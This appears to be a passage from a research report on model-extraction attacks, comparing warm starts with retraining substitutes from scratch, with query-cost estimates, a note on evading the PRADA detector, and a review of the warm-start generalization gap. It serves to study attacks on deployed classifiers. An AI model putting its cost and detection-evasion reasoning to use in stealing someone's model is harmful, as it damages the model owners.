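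Researchers in active learning have reported that continuing with old weights speeds up training, but Ash and Adams found that the warm starts that did best on unseen images took about as long as restarts. Those experiments used ordinary labels. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, give some reason to think that using a target's answers instead makes little difference to training speed. They trained image and text classifiers on the target's full probabilities, on its top label alone and on the true labels, and accuracy rose at about the same rate in all three cases. However, they didn't compare warm starts with restarts, and their inputs came from the target's own training data.

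Fine-tuning on only the new data saves computing time even if it doesn't converge faster, because each answer is used in only one training run. With the same number of epochs per round, the number of examples per epoch, summed over all rounds, would drop from 99,000 to 16,000 for ActiveThief and from 12,700 to 6,400 for the attack with six doublings. The doubling attack would save much less because most of its training from scratch takes place in the last round.

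### Paying for more rounds

The comparison between 10 and 20 rounds in ActiveThief shows how much extra training can help when the number of queries stays fixed. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the training set grows from 1,000 to 8,000 examples in both cases. Training processes 49,500 examples per epoch over 10 rounds and 94,500 over 20, so using 20 rounds takes 91% more computation if every run has the same number of epochs.

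Pal and colleagues also report results for a larger budget and for a target that returns probabilities as well as labels, and the results of the extra rounds can be compared with these. Each figure is the agreement achieved by the best selection strategy.

| Attack | Examples per epoch, all runs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 queries, 10 rounds | 49,500 | 95.80% | 64.20% | 72.71% |
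| 10,000 queries, 20 rounds | 94,500 | 96.74% | 64.23% | 72.78% |
| 15,000 queries, 10 rounds | 74,250 | 97.64% | 71.14% | 81.03% |
| 10,000 queries, 10 rounds, with probabilities | 49,500 | 98.61% | 77.29% | 86.90% |

Nearly doubling the training raised agreement by 0.94 points on MNIST and by 0.03 and 0.07 points on the other two datasets. The two smaller gains may well be chance. On MNIST, agreement under uncertainty-based selection fell from 97.43% to 96.77% when the budget grew from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, so differences between runs can be much larger than those gains. The 2019 version's Fashion-MNIST result, a gain of more than five points, is the only case where extra rounds clearly seem to have helped.

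Another 5,000 queries helped more than another ten rounds on all three datasets and added less training. At Amazon's $0.0001 per prediction, those queries would cost 50 cents. An attacker with cheap, unrestricted access should probably buy more queries before adding rounds.

Model stealing might not even need rounds. The random baseline, which trains only once, nearly matched the best selection strategies on MNIST (97.48% agreement versus 97.65%), beat them on CIFAR-10 (75.33% versus 73.47%) and did worse on traffic signs (82.14% versus 84.29%). It used 25,000 queries to their 20,000, but needed about a fifth of the training per epoch.

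### Measured running times

Juuti and colleagues report the running time of an entire multi-round attack. They attacked an MNIST classifier with 102,400 queries and three choices of training settings, and averaged over ten sets of seeds.

| Training settings | Average time |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' settings, with 10 epochs per round | 4.5 minutes |
| Copied from the target | 18 minutes |
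| Chosen by cross-validation on the seeds | 26 minutes |

The times include querying and training but not network delays. It is unclear whether the 26 minutes include the search for good settings. That search is small, since each trial trains on only the 100 seeds for at most 320 epochs.

Juuti and colleagues' pseudocode sets random weights only once, so these may be the times of warm starts. Training from fresh weights would take practically the same time, because all three settings fix the number of epochs in advance.

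The times also suggest that training wasn't the only slow part of the attack. The targets trained for 100 epochs, so a substitute with copied settings presumably trained for ten times as many epochs per round as one with Papernot and colleagues' settings. Yet the attack took only four times as long. Creating and labelling the synthetic inputs could account for part of the difference, as could a different batch size.

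Over a real network, waiting for answers could take longer than all the training. If each answer took a tenth of a second and the attacker sent one query at a time, 102,400 queries would take almost three hours. Sending many at once would shorten the wait but might attract attention.

### Training costs and query prices

At $0.0001 per prediction, the 102,400 queries in Juuti and colleagues' experiment would cost $10.24. The slowest version of the attack took 26 minutes, so its computing would cost as much only if a single GPU (the kind of processor normally used to train neural networks) rented for about $24 an hour. GPUs usually rent for far less, so queries are clearly the larger expense in this experiment, even when the substitute is retrained from scratch in every round.

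The two costs are closer for ActiveThief. Its 20,000 queries would cost $2 at the same price, but its training runs are much longer. The 4.5-minute attack processed about two million examples, or 7,600 per second. At that rate, ActiveThief's 9.9 to 99 million examples would take between 22 minutes and 3.6 hours. Computing would cost more than the queries if a GPU cost more than about $5.50 an hour at the low end of that range, or 55 cents at the high end. This estimate is rough because the networks and images differ between the two papers, but it puts the two costs in the same range. An attacker in this position could noticeably reduce the total cost by keeping the old weights, if the substitute then needed fewer epochs.

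Prices vary between services, and the Amazon figure is several years old. *Knockoff Nets* reports that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service can cost as little as $30. If the price per query were ten times higher, ActiveThief's queries would cost $20, more than the training except in the longest runs on an expensive GPU.

Queries can make data-free attacks very expensive. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 by hand would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper than the Amazon labels only if each answer cost less than $0.00012. With 3,000 queries on images like the target's own training data, the attacker would break even at 80 cents per answer. They list training as one of the costs of producing a model, but their formula includes only data collection and labels,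 so computing would be an extra cost.

Newer data-free attacks still need very many queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports that its substitute needs about two million queries to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would cost about $200 at the old Amazon price. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the paper tracks two of the attacks up to 10 million queries ($1,000 each) and an older one up to 30 million ($3,000).

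In attacks of this kind, the rounds are so small that continuing from the old weights is the only practical choice. If the two million inputs arrived in batches of 256, there would be about 7,800 rounds. Restarting in each round on all the data so far would process almost eight billion examples per epoch, by the formula for steady growth.

Saving queries can help an attacker avoid detection as well as save money. When Pal and colleagues ran the PRADA detector against Papernot and colleagues' attack, it detected the attack after 210 queries on MNIST, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on traffic signs. Attackers train the substitute on their own machines, where the target's owner can't observe how long training takes. An attacker worried about detection may therefore accept a large computing bill to avoid a few hundred suspicious queries.

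### Larger substitutes

The networks in these calculations are small by current standards. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) gives training times for larger ones. Its target, a general-purpose model for graph data, has 128 million weights and took 56 GPU-hours to train. The largest substitute has 11 million weights and trained in about five minutes on one GPU. If an attacker retrained that substitute from scratch each round on ActiveThief's schedule, training would take 6.2 times as long, or about 31 minutes, which is still less than 1% of the target's training time.

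Each training run takes much more computation when the substitute is a language model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a target with 70 billion weights and a substitute with 8 billion. That substitute has more than 16,000 times as many weights as Juuti and colleagues' MNIST network. The paper compares budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and trains a fresh substitute from the same pretrained model for each. An attacker who collected answers in those three steps and returned to the pretrained weights each time would process 11,100 examples per epoch across the three runs, only 11% more than in the last run alone. Ten equal rounds on ActiveThief's plan would bring the total back to about six times that of the last run.

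The number of examples is also a less reliable guide to how much computation training takes for some language-model attacks. In LoRD, which Liu and colleagues test, the substitute generates candidate answers during training and learns from them along with the target's answers. Another attack, GAD, trains a second model alongside the substitute to judge the answers. Both methods add computation without adding queries, so two attacks with the same query budget can require very different amounts of computation for training. Restarting would take more computation in the attack that does more work per answer.

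## Whether a warm start harms generalization

Restarting is worth the extra computation only if keeping the old weights gives a worse substitute. Ash and Adams give the strongest general argument that it does. They trained networks on the same data, starting some from old weights and others from random ones. Both groups fitted the training images about equally well, but the networks that started from old weights usually did worse on new images. This loss in test performance is called the *warm-start gap*.

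The gap is a good reason to restart a substitute only if it persists when people train networks well and also appears in the kind of training that attackers do. Later results conflict on the first condition. None of the experiments below involves a target model, so any conclusion about model stealing is extrapolated from ordinary training.

### Half the data, then all of it

Ash and Adams split a training set at random into two halves. One network trained on the first half until it stopped improving, then continued on both halves together. Another started from random weights and trained on both halves together. They ran this comparison with ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network), a simpler three-layer network and logistic regression. They trained each with either Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images. The datasets were CIFAR-10,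 CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street.

Each cell below gives the percentage of unseen images that the network labelled correctly, after a restart and then after a warm start.

| Network and optimiser | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0 / 74.4 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 93.6 / 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2 / 51.7 | 18.2 / 15.5 | 89.4 / 87.5 |
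| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 / 36.1 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 76.7 / 69.4 |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0 / 37.4 | 10.3 / 9.4 | 76.5 / 75.4 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8 / 33.3 | 10.2 / 9.9 | 22.4 / 22.2 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5 / 39.6 | 16.9 / 16.3 | 28.0 / 28.0 |

The warm-started networks learned from the second half of the data, but they gained less than networks trained from scratch on all of it. With Adam on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 70.5% after training on the first half. Continuing from those weights on all the images added 3.9 points, while training from scratch on all the images added 7.5. On CIFAR-100, the first-half score was 31.5%, and continuing added 3.5 points while training from scratch added 9.9.

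Logistic regression lost at most 0.9 points, and most of its differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The reason is that its error function $L$ is convex, which means that for any two sets of weights $a$ and $b$,

$$L\big(\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}L(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(b).$$

Two separate minima with the same error would break this rule, because the error between them would rise above the average of the two. A long enough training run therefore reaches the same lowest error from any starting point, so the small differences in the table are probably due to some runs stopping before they reached it.

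### Adding a little data at a time

Most attacks have more than two stages, so the experiment in which Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time resembles them more closely. After each addition, the warm-started ResNet-18 converged much faster on CIFAR-10 than the restarted one, but its accuracy fell further behind as the data accumulated. They saw the same pattern with a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews.

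In *DASH*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on four datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They divided each training set into 50 equal parts, added one part per round, and trained ResNet-18 with SGD until it labelled 99.9% of the training images correctly. They reported figures for the final round.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, restart | Test accuracy, warm start | Training steps in last round, restart | Training steps in last round, warm start |
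|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.69% | 9.57% | 30,237 | 3,388 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.52% | 25.12% | 10,557 | 1,173 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.32% | 63.53% | 5,161 | 1,173 |
| SVHN | 86.27% | 84.01% | 5,552 | 938 |

The warm start needed four to nine times fewer steps in the last round. An attacker would save that many steps only with a similar stopping rule.

In the two-stage experiment, Ash and Adams found a smaller gap when the first stage included a larger share of the data. A network warm-started every round may still generalize worse in late rounds, even though most of the query set is old by then. Before Shin and colleagues' last round, the network had already trained on 98% of the images, yet on Tiny ImageNet it still finished 16 points behind. The damage probably occurred in early rounds, when the training set was small, and later rounds didn't undo it.

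An attacker can't judge the risk of a warm start from the size of the latest batch of queries. ActiveThief's last round adds less than a tenth of the final training set, but its first substitute trains on only an eighth of that set. If the training set doubles six times, the first substitute trains on less than 2% of the final set.

### Tuning, stopping early and regularizing

Ash and Adams tested whether different training settings would let warm-started networks generalize as well as networks trained from scratch. They tried batch sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128 and learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and let the two stages use different values. Some warm-started networks then matched those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, not counting the first stage. Leaving out the first stage is reasonable for model stealing too, since the attacker has to train the early substitutes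 anyway to choose queries.

With the original settings, a warm start reached 50.8% accuracy in an average of 13.6 minutes, while a restart reached 55.2% in 34.0 minutes. The search found no settings that gave the attacker both the shorter training time and the higher accuracy. This is the best evidence for restarting by default, but it covers only one network, one dataset and constant learning rates.

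Stopping the first stage early didn't reliably help either. Ash and Adams saved the network's weights every five epochs during the first stage and started the second stage from each saved version. They report worse generalization even when the first stage lasted only a few epochs.

In a similar experiment with ResNet-18 and a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, Shin and colleagues found that a short first stage did no harm. Test accuracy fell only when the first stage continued past roughly 50% accuracy on the half of the data it used. The two results may be compatible, since a ResNet can reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after only a few epochs. One reviewer of Ash and Adams also thought that their plot showed a smaller difference in the first few epochs than later.

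Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, raised accuracy in some cases but did not close the gap between warm starts and restarts. Ash and Adams tried three methods, each at four strengths: a penalty on large weights ($L_2$ regularization), a penalty on overconfident predictions, and training on adversarial examples. In all twelve cases, the warm start scored between 2.4 and 8.8 points lower than the restart. With the strongest weight penalty, accuracy was 72.7% for a restart and 63.9% for a warm start, although these scores varied a good deal between runs.

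The case for restarting is also weaker because the warm start with a strong penalty scored almost eight points higher than the ordinary SGD restart, which reached 56.2%. An attacker with a poor training recipe might gain more from improving it than from discarding the old weights.

### Unequal gradients and memorized noise

Ash and Adams suspect that the gap arises because old and new images produce gradients of different sizes. With cross-entropy loss, if the network gives the correct label a probability of $p$, the gradient with respect to that label's score is $p - 1$. An old image with $p = 0.99$ contributes $-0.01$, while a new image with $p = 0.30$ contributes $-0.70$, which is seventy times as large. A restarted network begins without this imbalance because all the images are new to it.

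During the second stage, the average gradients measured on the new half of the data were much larger than those on the old half. Shrinking the old weights before that stage evened out the gradients and closed the generalization gap. But shrinking also changes other things, including how far each training step moves the weights relative to their size, so the result doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the gap.

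Shin and colleagues use a simplified model of learning to offer a reason why an imbalance would do harm, even though a network that already classifies the old images correctly ought to concentrate on the new ones. In their model, each image contains features shared with others of its class, such as a cat's face, and noise unique to it, such as a particular patch of grass. The network learns a feature only if it appears in enough of the images that the network still gets wrong. It fits the remaining images by memorizing their noise, after which they no longer contribute any gradient.

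For example, suppose each round adds 100 images, 40 of them contain a certain feature, and the network needs 50 such images to learn it. The first round has too few, so the network memorizes those 40 images. In the second round, a restarted network sees 80 images with the feature and learns it. A warm-started network has already memorized the old 40, so it gets no gradient from them. Only the new 40 count, which is again too few, so it memorizes those as well. This repeats in every later round, however many images the attacker collects in total.

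Let $n$ be the number of images added per round and $\gamma$ the number needed to learn a feature. After the first round, some images can't yet be classified from the features the network has learned. For each feature still unlearned, take the share of a round's images that contain it and belong to this group, and let $\delta$ be the largest such share. Shin and colleagues prove that a warm start is never more accurate than a restart in their model, and that it is strictly less accurate after $J$ rounds once

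$$J > \frac{\gamma}{\delta n}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $50/(0.4 \times 100) = 1.25$, so the warm start falls behind in the second round. They also prove that the warm start takes less training time, measured by how many images the network has yet to fit at the start of each round.

The model accounts for several of the experimental results. A short first stage does little harm because the network learns features before it starts memorizing. The gap is larger on Tiny ImageNet than on SVHN because harder images require the network to learn more features. But the model exaggerates the damage, since its warm-started network never learns another feature after the first round, while Ash and Adams' networks did improve when they got the second half of the data. Because the model assumes that gradients from memorized images disappear completely, it isn't separate evidence that the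 imbalance matters.

Experiments with wrong labels give mixed support to the missing-gradient explanation. Shin and colleagues cite Igl and colleagues (2020), who found that networks generalized better after starting with random labels than after starting with a small set of correct ones. Once the labels are corrected, the network is wrong about the images it had memorized, so those images produce gradients again. But in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) randomized up to half of the labels in the first stage, corrected them in the second, and found that more wrong labels led to lower final accuracy. Both results can be right because the experiments make different comparisons, but missing gradients alone don't easily explain why extra wrong labels did lasting harm.

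### Steps that become too small

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) puts more of the blame on the size of the training steps. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. What matters in these networks is how large a step is compared with the weights. For a learning rate $\eta$ and weights of overall size $\|\theta\|$, the *effective learning rate* is

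$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2} \text{ for SGD}, \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ for Adam}.$$

If the weights double in size during the first stage, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter with SGD and to half with Adam. Many training schedules also lower $\eta$ itself over time. A warm-started network may then take steps large enough to fit the new images but too small to replace the features it learned from the old ones.

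Lyle and colleagues tested whether a warm start harms generalization by training networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 images for 70 epochs, then on all of them for another 70. When they rescaled the weights to their original size during training and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, the networks reached the same final accuracy whatever share of the images they had seen first. Raising the learning rate without controlling the size of the weights gave worse results and changed the learned features less, even though the updates were similar in size.

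Lyle and colleagues' result fits the search by Ash and Adams, in which the best warm starts ended with weights that had little correlation with their initial weights. It doesn't show that a warm start can match a restart in less time, because they trained every network for the same number of epochs.

Weight size can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of training warm-started networks and found no consistent relationship between weight size and test accuracy. The learning rate may matter more because a large step can push the network out of a poor solution, regardless of what made that solution hard to leave.

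Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, give a mathematical account of how a network could get stuck. They define regions of the weight space that gradient descent cannot leave once it enters. For example, a unit that outputs zero for every training input gets no gradient, so it stays at zero. They argue that training tends to compress the network's representations, which helps it generalize as long as the data stay the same but also steers it into these regions. Their work concerns data that change over time, so it remains open whether it explains the warm-start gap, where old and new images come from the same source.

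### Loss of plasticity

Since Ash and Adams' paper, researchers have usually discussed the warm-start gap as a form of *loss of plasticity*, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. A network may lose *trainability*, meaning it can no longer fit new training data well, or *generalizability*, meaning it fits the new data but does worse on unseen data. Ash and Adams' networks lost only generalizability. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) says the relationship between the two is unsettled and that papers often mix the terms.

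Many proposed remedies target trainability rather than generalization. Lee and colleagues tested four of them on warm-started networks. All four helped the networks fit the training data faster, but none improved accuracy on unseen data. Shin and colleagues likewise found that several methods designed for data that changes over time, such as reviving inactive units and pulling the weights back towards their initial values, didn't solve the warm-start problem on CIFAR-10.

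The usual warning signs of lost plasticity are no more reliable. *FIRE* (2026) lists inactive units, shifts in units' inputs, a collapse in feature variety and growing weights as possible signs. Lee and colleagues measured weight size, the share of active units and feature variety, and none consistently tracked test accuracy. An attacker therefore couldn't rely on these measures to decide when to retrain the substitute from scratch.

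*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier experiments exaggerated loss of plasticity by switching abruptly between tasks, and it finds less loss when the task changes gradually. This offers little reassurance about warm starts, because in Ash and Adams' experiments the task didn't change at all, and the gap grew even when they added only 1,000 images at a time.

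*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models on text whose language changed in cycles, and the models became less able to adapt to new data. There was also evidence of this when the mix of languages stayed constant. The problem appeared later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights, so the paper concludes that size alone can't prevent it. This is a loss of trainability over a long training run, so we can infer little from it about a language-model substitute that trains on, say, 10,000 answers over a few rounds.

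### Objections and failures to replicate

Ash and Adams' best ResNet-18 labeled 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a well-trained one labels more than 90%. They didn't use data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images, such as flips or crops, each time they are used. Almost everyone who trains image classifiers uses augmentation, and it makes memorizing an image's exact pixels harder. If memorization causes the gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch, leaving out augmentation would make that gap larger than normal.

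One reviewer of Ash and Adams warned that a small, fixed learning rate could itself cause poor generalization, and asked for a learning-rate schedule and a test on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Another doubted that the effect would extend beyond small images, since researchers routinely fine-tune ImageNet-trained networks with good results.

Some of these objections have at least partial answers:

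- **Learning-rate schedule.** Ash and Adams added one experiment with a schedule, in which they supplied 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, and the gap remained.
- **Large datasets.** Shin and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment on ImageNet with first stages of 30, 50, 70 and 150 epochs. Starting the second stage after 30 epochs did no harm, but accuracy declined with longer first stages, especially beyond 50 epochs.
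- **Fine-tuning from another dataset.** Ash and Adams trained ResNet-18 on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. The old weights often helped when the second dataset was small, but there was frequently a point beyond which random weights did better.

Several groups have repeated the original two-stage experiment or a variant of it. Kireev, Mohtashami and Pajouheshgar (2021) published a replication study, *[Re] Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. Saeed (2023), in *Introducing Levels of Reproduction and Replication in Machine Learning*, reused some code from an earlier replication and says that his results matched the original, but gives no figures. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained for 100 epochs on half the data and then 100 on all of it, and again treated the lower accuracy of warm starts as a problem to solve.

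Lee and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They used four pairs of datasets and networks, from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet, and tuned the learning rate for each. The first stage used between 10% and 100% of the data, with up to half of the labels randomized. Smaller first sets led to lower final accuracy. But the first stage always had the same number of training steps, so a network that began with 10% of the data went through that data 1,000 times. This much repetition strongly encourages a network to memorize its early data, so the test may exaggerate the harm from starting small.

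Augmentation recovered much of the lost accuracy under the harshest of these conditions, with 10% of the data and half of the labels randomized. Warm starts with augmentation did about as well as restarts without it, and restarts with augmentation did better than both.

*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* is more favourable to warm starts. It reports extensive experiments with standard training methods, including augmentation, in which warm starts generalized as well as restarts. This held for training networks from random weights, fine-tuning pretrained models and training foundation models (large general-purpose models). If the result holds up, the main argument for restarting does not apply under the conditions in which a competent attacker would train a substitute.

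The two augmentation results don't necessarily conflict. Lee and colleagues' network had spent 1,000 epochs on a small set with many wrong labels, which is far from standard practice. Augmentation plausibly removes the gap in ordinary cases but can't fully repair a network after such a bad start. Its effect between these extremes is less clear, for example with a few hundred correctly labelled images and a long first stage.

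### Which attacks are most exposed

The evidence suggests the gap in generalization between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch depends mainly on how much a network memorizes while it has little data. The gap shrinks when the first training set is large, early training is brief, the task is easy, or the network is trained with data augmentation. Published attacks differ in all of these respects.

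A warm start probably does little harm to attacks on MNIST. Lee and colleagues found that a three-layer network on MNIST lost much less accuracy than a larger network on Tiny ImageNet, and further tests suggested that the dataset mattered more than the network. Papernot and colleagues' attack also trains so briefly in each round that its first substitute may not memorize much, although a warm start would add more passes over the seeds with each round.

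ActiveThief is more exposed to this harm, particularly on CIFAR-10, because its first substitute can train for a long time on a small set of seeds. Keeping the version with the best validation score offers some protection, since that version may predate the worst of the memorization. But even a few epochs harmed generalization in Ash and Adams' experiment.

Augmentation requires no extra queries if the attacker reuses the target's answer to the original image for every altered copy. However, the target might label some flipped or cropped copies differently. This is less of a problem in ordinary training, since a flipped picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Augmentation could therefore close the gap in accuracy while teaching the substitute some answers that the target wouldn't give.

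## Whether the harm shows up as lower fidelity

In a limited search, we found no extraction experiment that changes only the substitute's starting weights between rounds and reports agreement with the target. One may exist in a thesis, an appendix or a code repository, but for now we can only infer how a warm start affects fidelity.

The nearest experiments either change another variable as well or don't measure fidelity. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) tests the effect of a pretraining stage in an extraction attack, but measures it by accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues report agreement for substitutes with and without ImageNet weights, but those substitutes also have different architectures. Pretraining the target also made a difference in their results. In attacks that used artificial data, their substitute without pretraining had 17% lower agreement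 when the target was pretrained than when it wasn't.

Xiao, Hu and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), start the substitute from an estimate of the target's weights computed from a small set of early queries. They report gains in agreement of up to 58.10%, but that figure also includes the effects of widening the network and adding a final round of fine-tuning.

The missing experiment would be easy to run by modifying the CleverHans tutorial. To test restarts, the loop would have to build a new substitute in each round. The script reports the substitute's accuracy and the target's accuracy on adversarial examples, but it doesn't compare the two models' labels on ordinary test images, so that comparison would have to be added.

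### From accuracy to agreement

Accuracy and agreement can differ only on inputs that the target gets wrong, so

$$|\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy}| \le 1 - \text{target's accuracy}.$$

Suppose the target is right 95% of the time, a restarted substitute 75% and a warm-started one 70%. The restarted substitute's agreement with the target must then lie between 70% and 80%, and the warm-started one's between 65% and 75%. These ranges overlap, so a warm start could lower accuracy by five points without lowering agreement. That is unlikely, though, because either the restarted substitute's extra correct answers would have to fall mostly on the few inputs that the target gets wrong, or the warm-started substitute would have to copy many more of the target's errors.

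Accuracy and agreement usually rise and fall together while the substitute is clearly worse than the target. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an SVHN classifier with 97.36% accuracy and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75%. They trained substitutes either on the queried images alone or with MixMatch, a method that also learns from unqueried images by guessing their labels. Each cell lists accuracy, then agreement.

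| Dataset | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |

Agreement is higher than accuracy in every cell, by 0.23 to 0.86 points. The comparison between training methods is the most useful here because it holds the number of queries fixed. With 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10, MixMatch added 6.78 points of accuracy and 6.62 points of agreement. If a warm start lowers a substitute's accuracy by several points, it will probably lower agreement by about as much.

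Xiao, Ye and colleagues, in *MExMI* (2022), expected accuracy and fidelity to be less closely linked. They use semi-supervised training, the family of methods that includes MixMatch, only to raise accuracy, and warn that it can make the copy agree less with the target's labels. The table shows no sign of this, but the attacker there drew queries from the target's own training images, which is an unusually favourable case.

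The link between accuracy and fidelity breaks once the substitute is about as accurate as the target. The clearest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" whose outputs, and usually training data, are available. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled a ResNet-56 into an identical network on CIFAR-100. With little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added synthetic images, its agreement with the teacher rose, but it lost that advantage in accuracy.

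In another experiment, they trained a teacher made of several networks on half of CIFAR-100. Students that learned from the teacher's answers on that half were more accurate than students that learned from its answers on the other half, but agreed with the teacher less. A warm start could likewise lower accuracy while raising agreement in a substitute that already rivals its target. ActiveThief's substitutes on CIFAR-10 reached only about 64% agreement after 10,000 queries, so they are probably far from that point.

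Much of the agreement between two models comes from both being right. In an attack on a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, Jagielski and colleagues trained one network on ordinary ImageNet labels and another of the same design on the target's probabilities. On a looser measure that considers each model's top five labels, the first network agreed with the target 95.11% of the time without having seen any of its answers, and the second agreed 96.24% of the time.

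Stanton and colleagues similarly found that students trained to imitate one teacher often agreed with a different teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own students did. So a warm start can lower agreement with the target just by making the substitute a worse classifier, even if it damages nothing specific to the target.

### The limit that randomness sets

Suppose an attacker trains two substitutes on identical answers, changing only the random choices made during training. If the substitutes label an input differently, at least one of the labels is partly due to chance rather than to the target. Jagielski and colleagues use this argument to explain why learning from answers can't produce a perfect copy. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, agreement stayed below 94% even when the only remaining randomness was small variations in the GPU's arithmetic. They observed that agreement was easiest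 to achieve on typical-looking images.

Xiao and colleagues (2025) report a similar limit for a more complex network. They gave ActiveThief the target's architecture, initial weights, training images and optimiser settings, but the substitute still agreed with the target on only 94.25% of CIFAR test images.

Retraining from scratch therefore replaces one random outcome with another, so it isn't a way to reach near-perfect agreement. It helps only if the earlier rounds have left the substitute worse than a typical fresh run would.

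### Starting close to the target

Stanton and colleagues also tested directly whether the student's starting weights affect how well it imitates the teacher. They distilled a ResNet-20 into an identical network on CIFAR-100, starting the student at a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_T$ and random weights $r$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\theta_T + (1-\lambda)r.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student converged to a poor solution and often disagreed with the teacher even on its own training images. At 0.375, agreement on those images jumped to nearly 100%, because the student now started close enough to the teacher to reach the same valley of the error surface during training.

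Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights gave no such benefit. Over ten trials, its agreement with the teacher on test images averaged 77.10%, compared with 77.17% when it started from unrelated random weights.

The $\lambda$ experiment gives no reason to expect better agreement with the target from a warm start than from a restart, or the reverse. The previous round's substitute has already learned from the target, but a substitute can give many of the same answers with quite different weights. For example, Jagielski and colleagues point out that reordering the units within a layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The students that started far from the teacher learned from its answers without reaching its valley, and the previous round's substitute has probably settled in a valley of its own too. A warm start would continue from there, while a restart would most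 likely end up in yet another valley.

### How learning from a target could change the gap

None of the evidence found measures the warm-start gap in a substitute trained on a target's answers. Extraction differs from ordinary training in ways that could make the gap larger or smaller. The suggestions here about the direction of each effect are inferences from the proposed causes of the gap, not experimental results.

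People sometimes mislabel images or disagree about hard ones, and a network can fit such labels only by memorizing them. A target's labels all come from one function, which a substitute of the same design could in principle reproduce exactly. This should narrow the gap a little, but it won't close it, because the images still contain incidental details to memorize and the function can be hard to learn. Stanton and colleagues got over 99% test agreement between two small networks on MNIST when they supplied enough images. In a similar experiment with two ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest training set.

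If the target returns full probabilities instead of only its top label, the gap should narrow further. When the target gives a class probability $q$ and the substitute gives it $p$, the gradient with respect to the substitute's score for that class is $p - q$. With only the top label, $q$ counts as 1, so an old image with $p = 0.99$ contributes almost nothing. If the target's real probability was 0.80, the same image contributes $+0.19$ and still corrects the substitute. Old images would then carry more weight relative to new ones. The substitute's weights would also tend to grow less, because training would push less toward ever more confident predictions.

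It is hard to train a student to match its teacher's probabilities. In Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments, which used training images with random crops and flips, the student agreed with the teacher on only 78.95% of those images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Many old examples would therefore still produce useful gradients when new ones were added.

It is much less clear whether chosen or synthetic queries would widen or narrow the gap between fine-tuning and retraining. An attacker who picks the inputs that the substitute is least sure about adds examples with unusually large gradients, which should widen the gap if unequal gradients cause it. But in Shin and colleagues' model, a warm-started network misses a feature when too few of the new images contain it. Careful selection could narrow the gap by putting enough images with that feature into one round.

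Synthetic queries may also drift from round to round. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* trains the substitute on stored earlier inputs to prevent the forgetting expected as the generated data shift. Drift is a greater danger for fine-tuning on new data alone than for a warm start, which trains on every stored pair.

Whether the harm shows up as lower fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Ash and Adams tested their networks on images from the same source as the training images, while ActiveThief trains a substitute on ImageNet pictures and tests it on digits or traffic signs. Details memorized from photographs of dogs and boats could lower its fidelity more on such images, or have no effect there.

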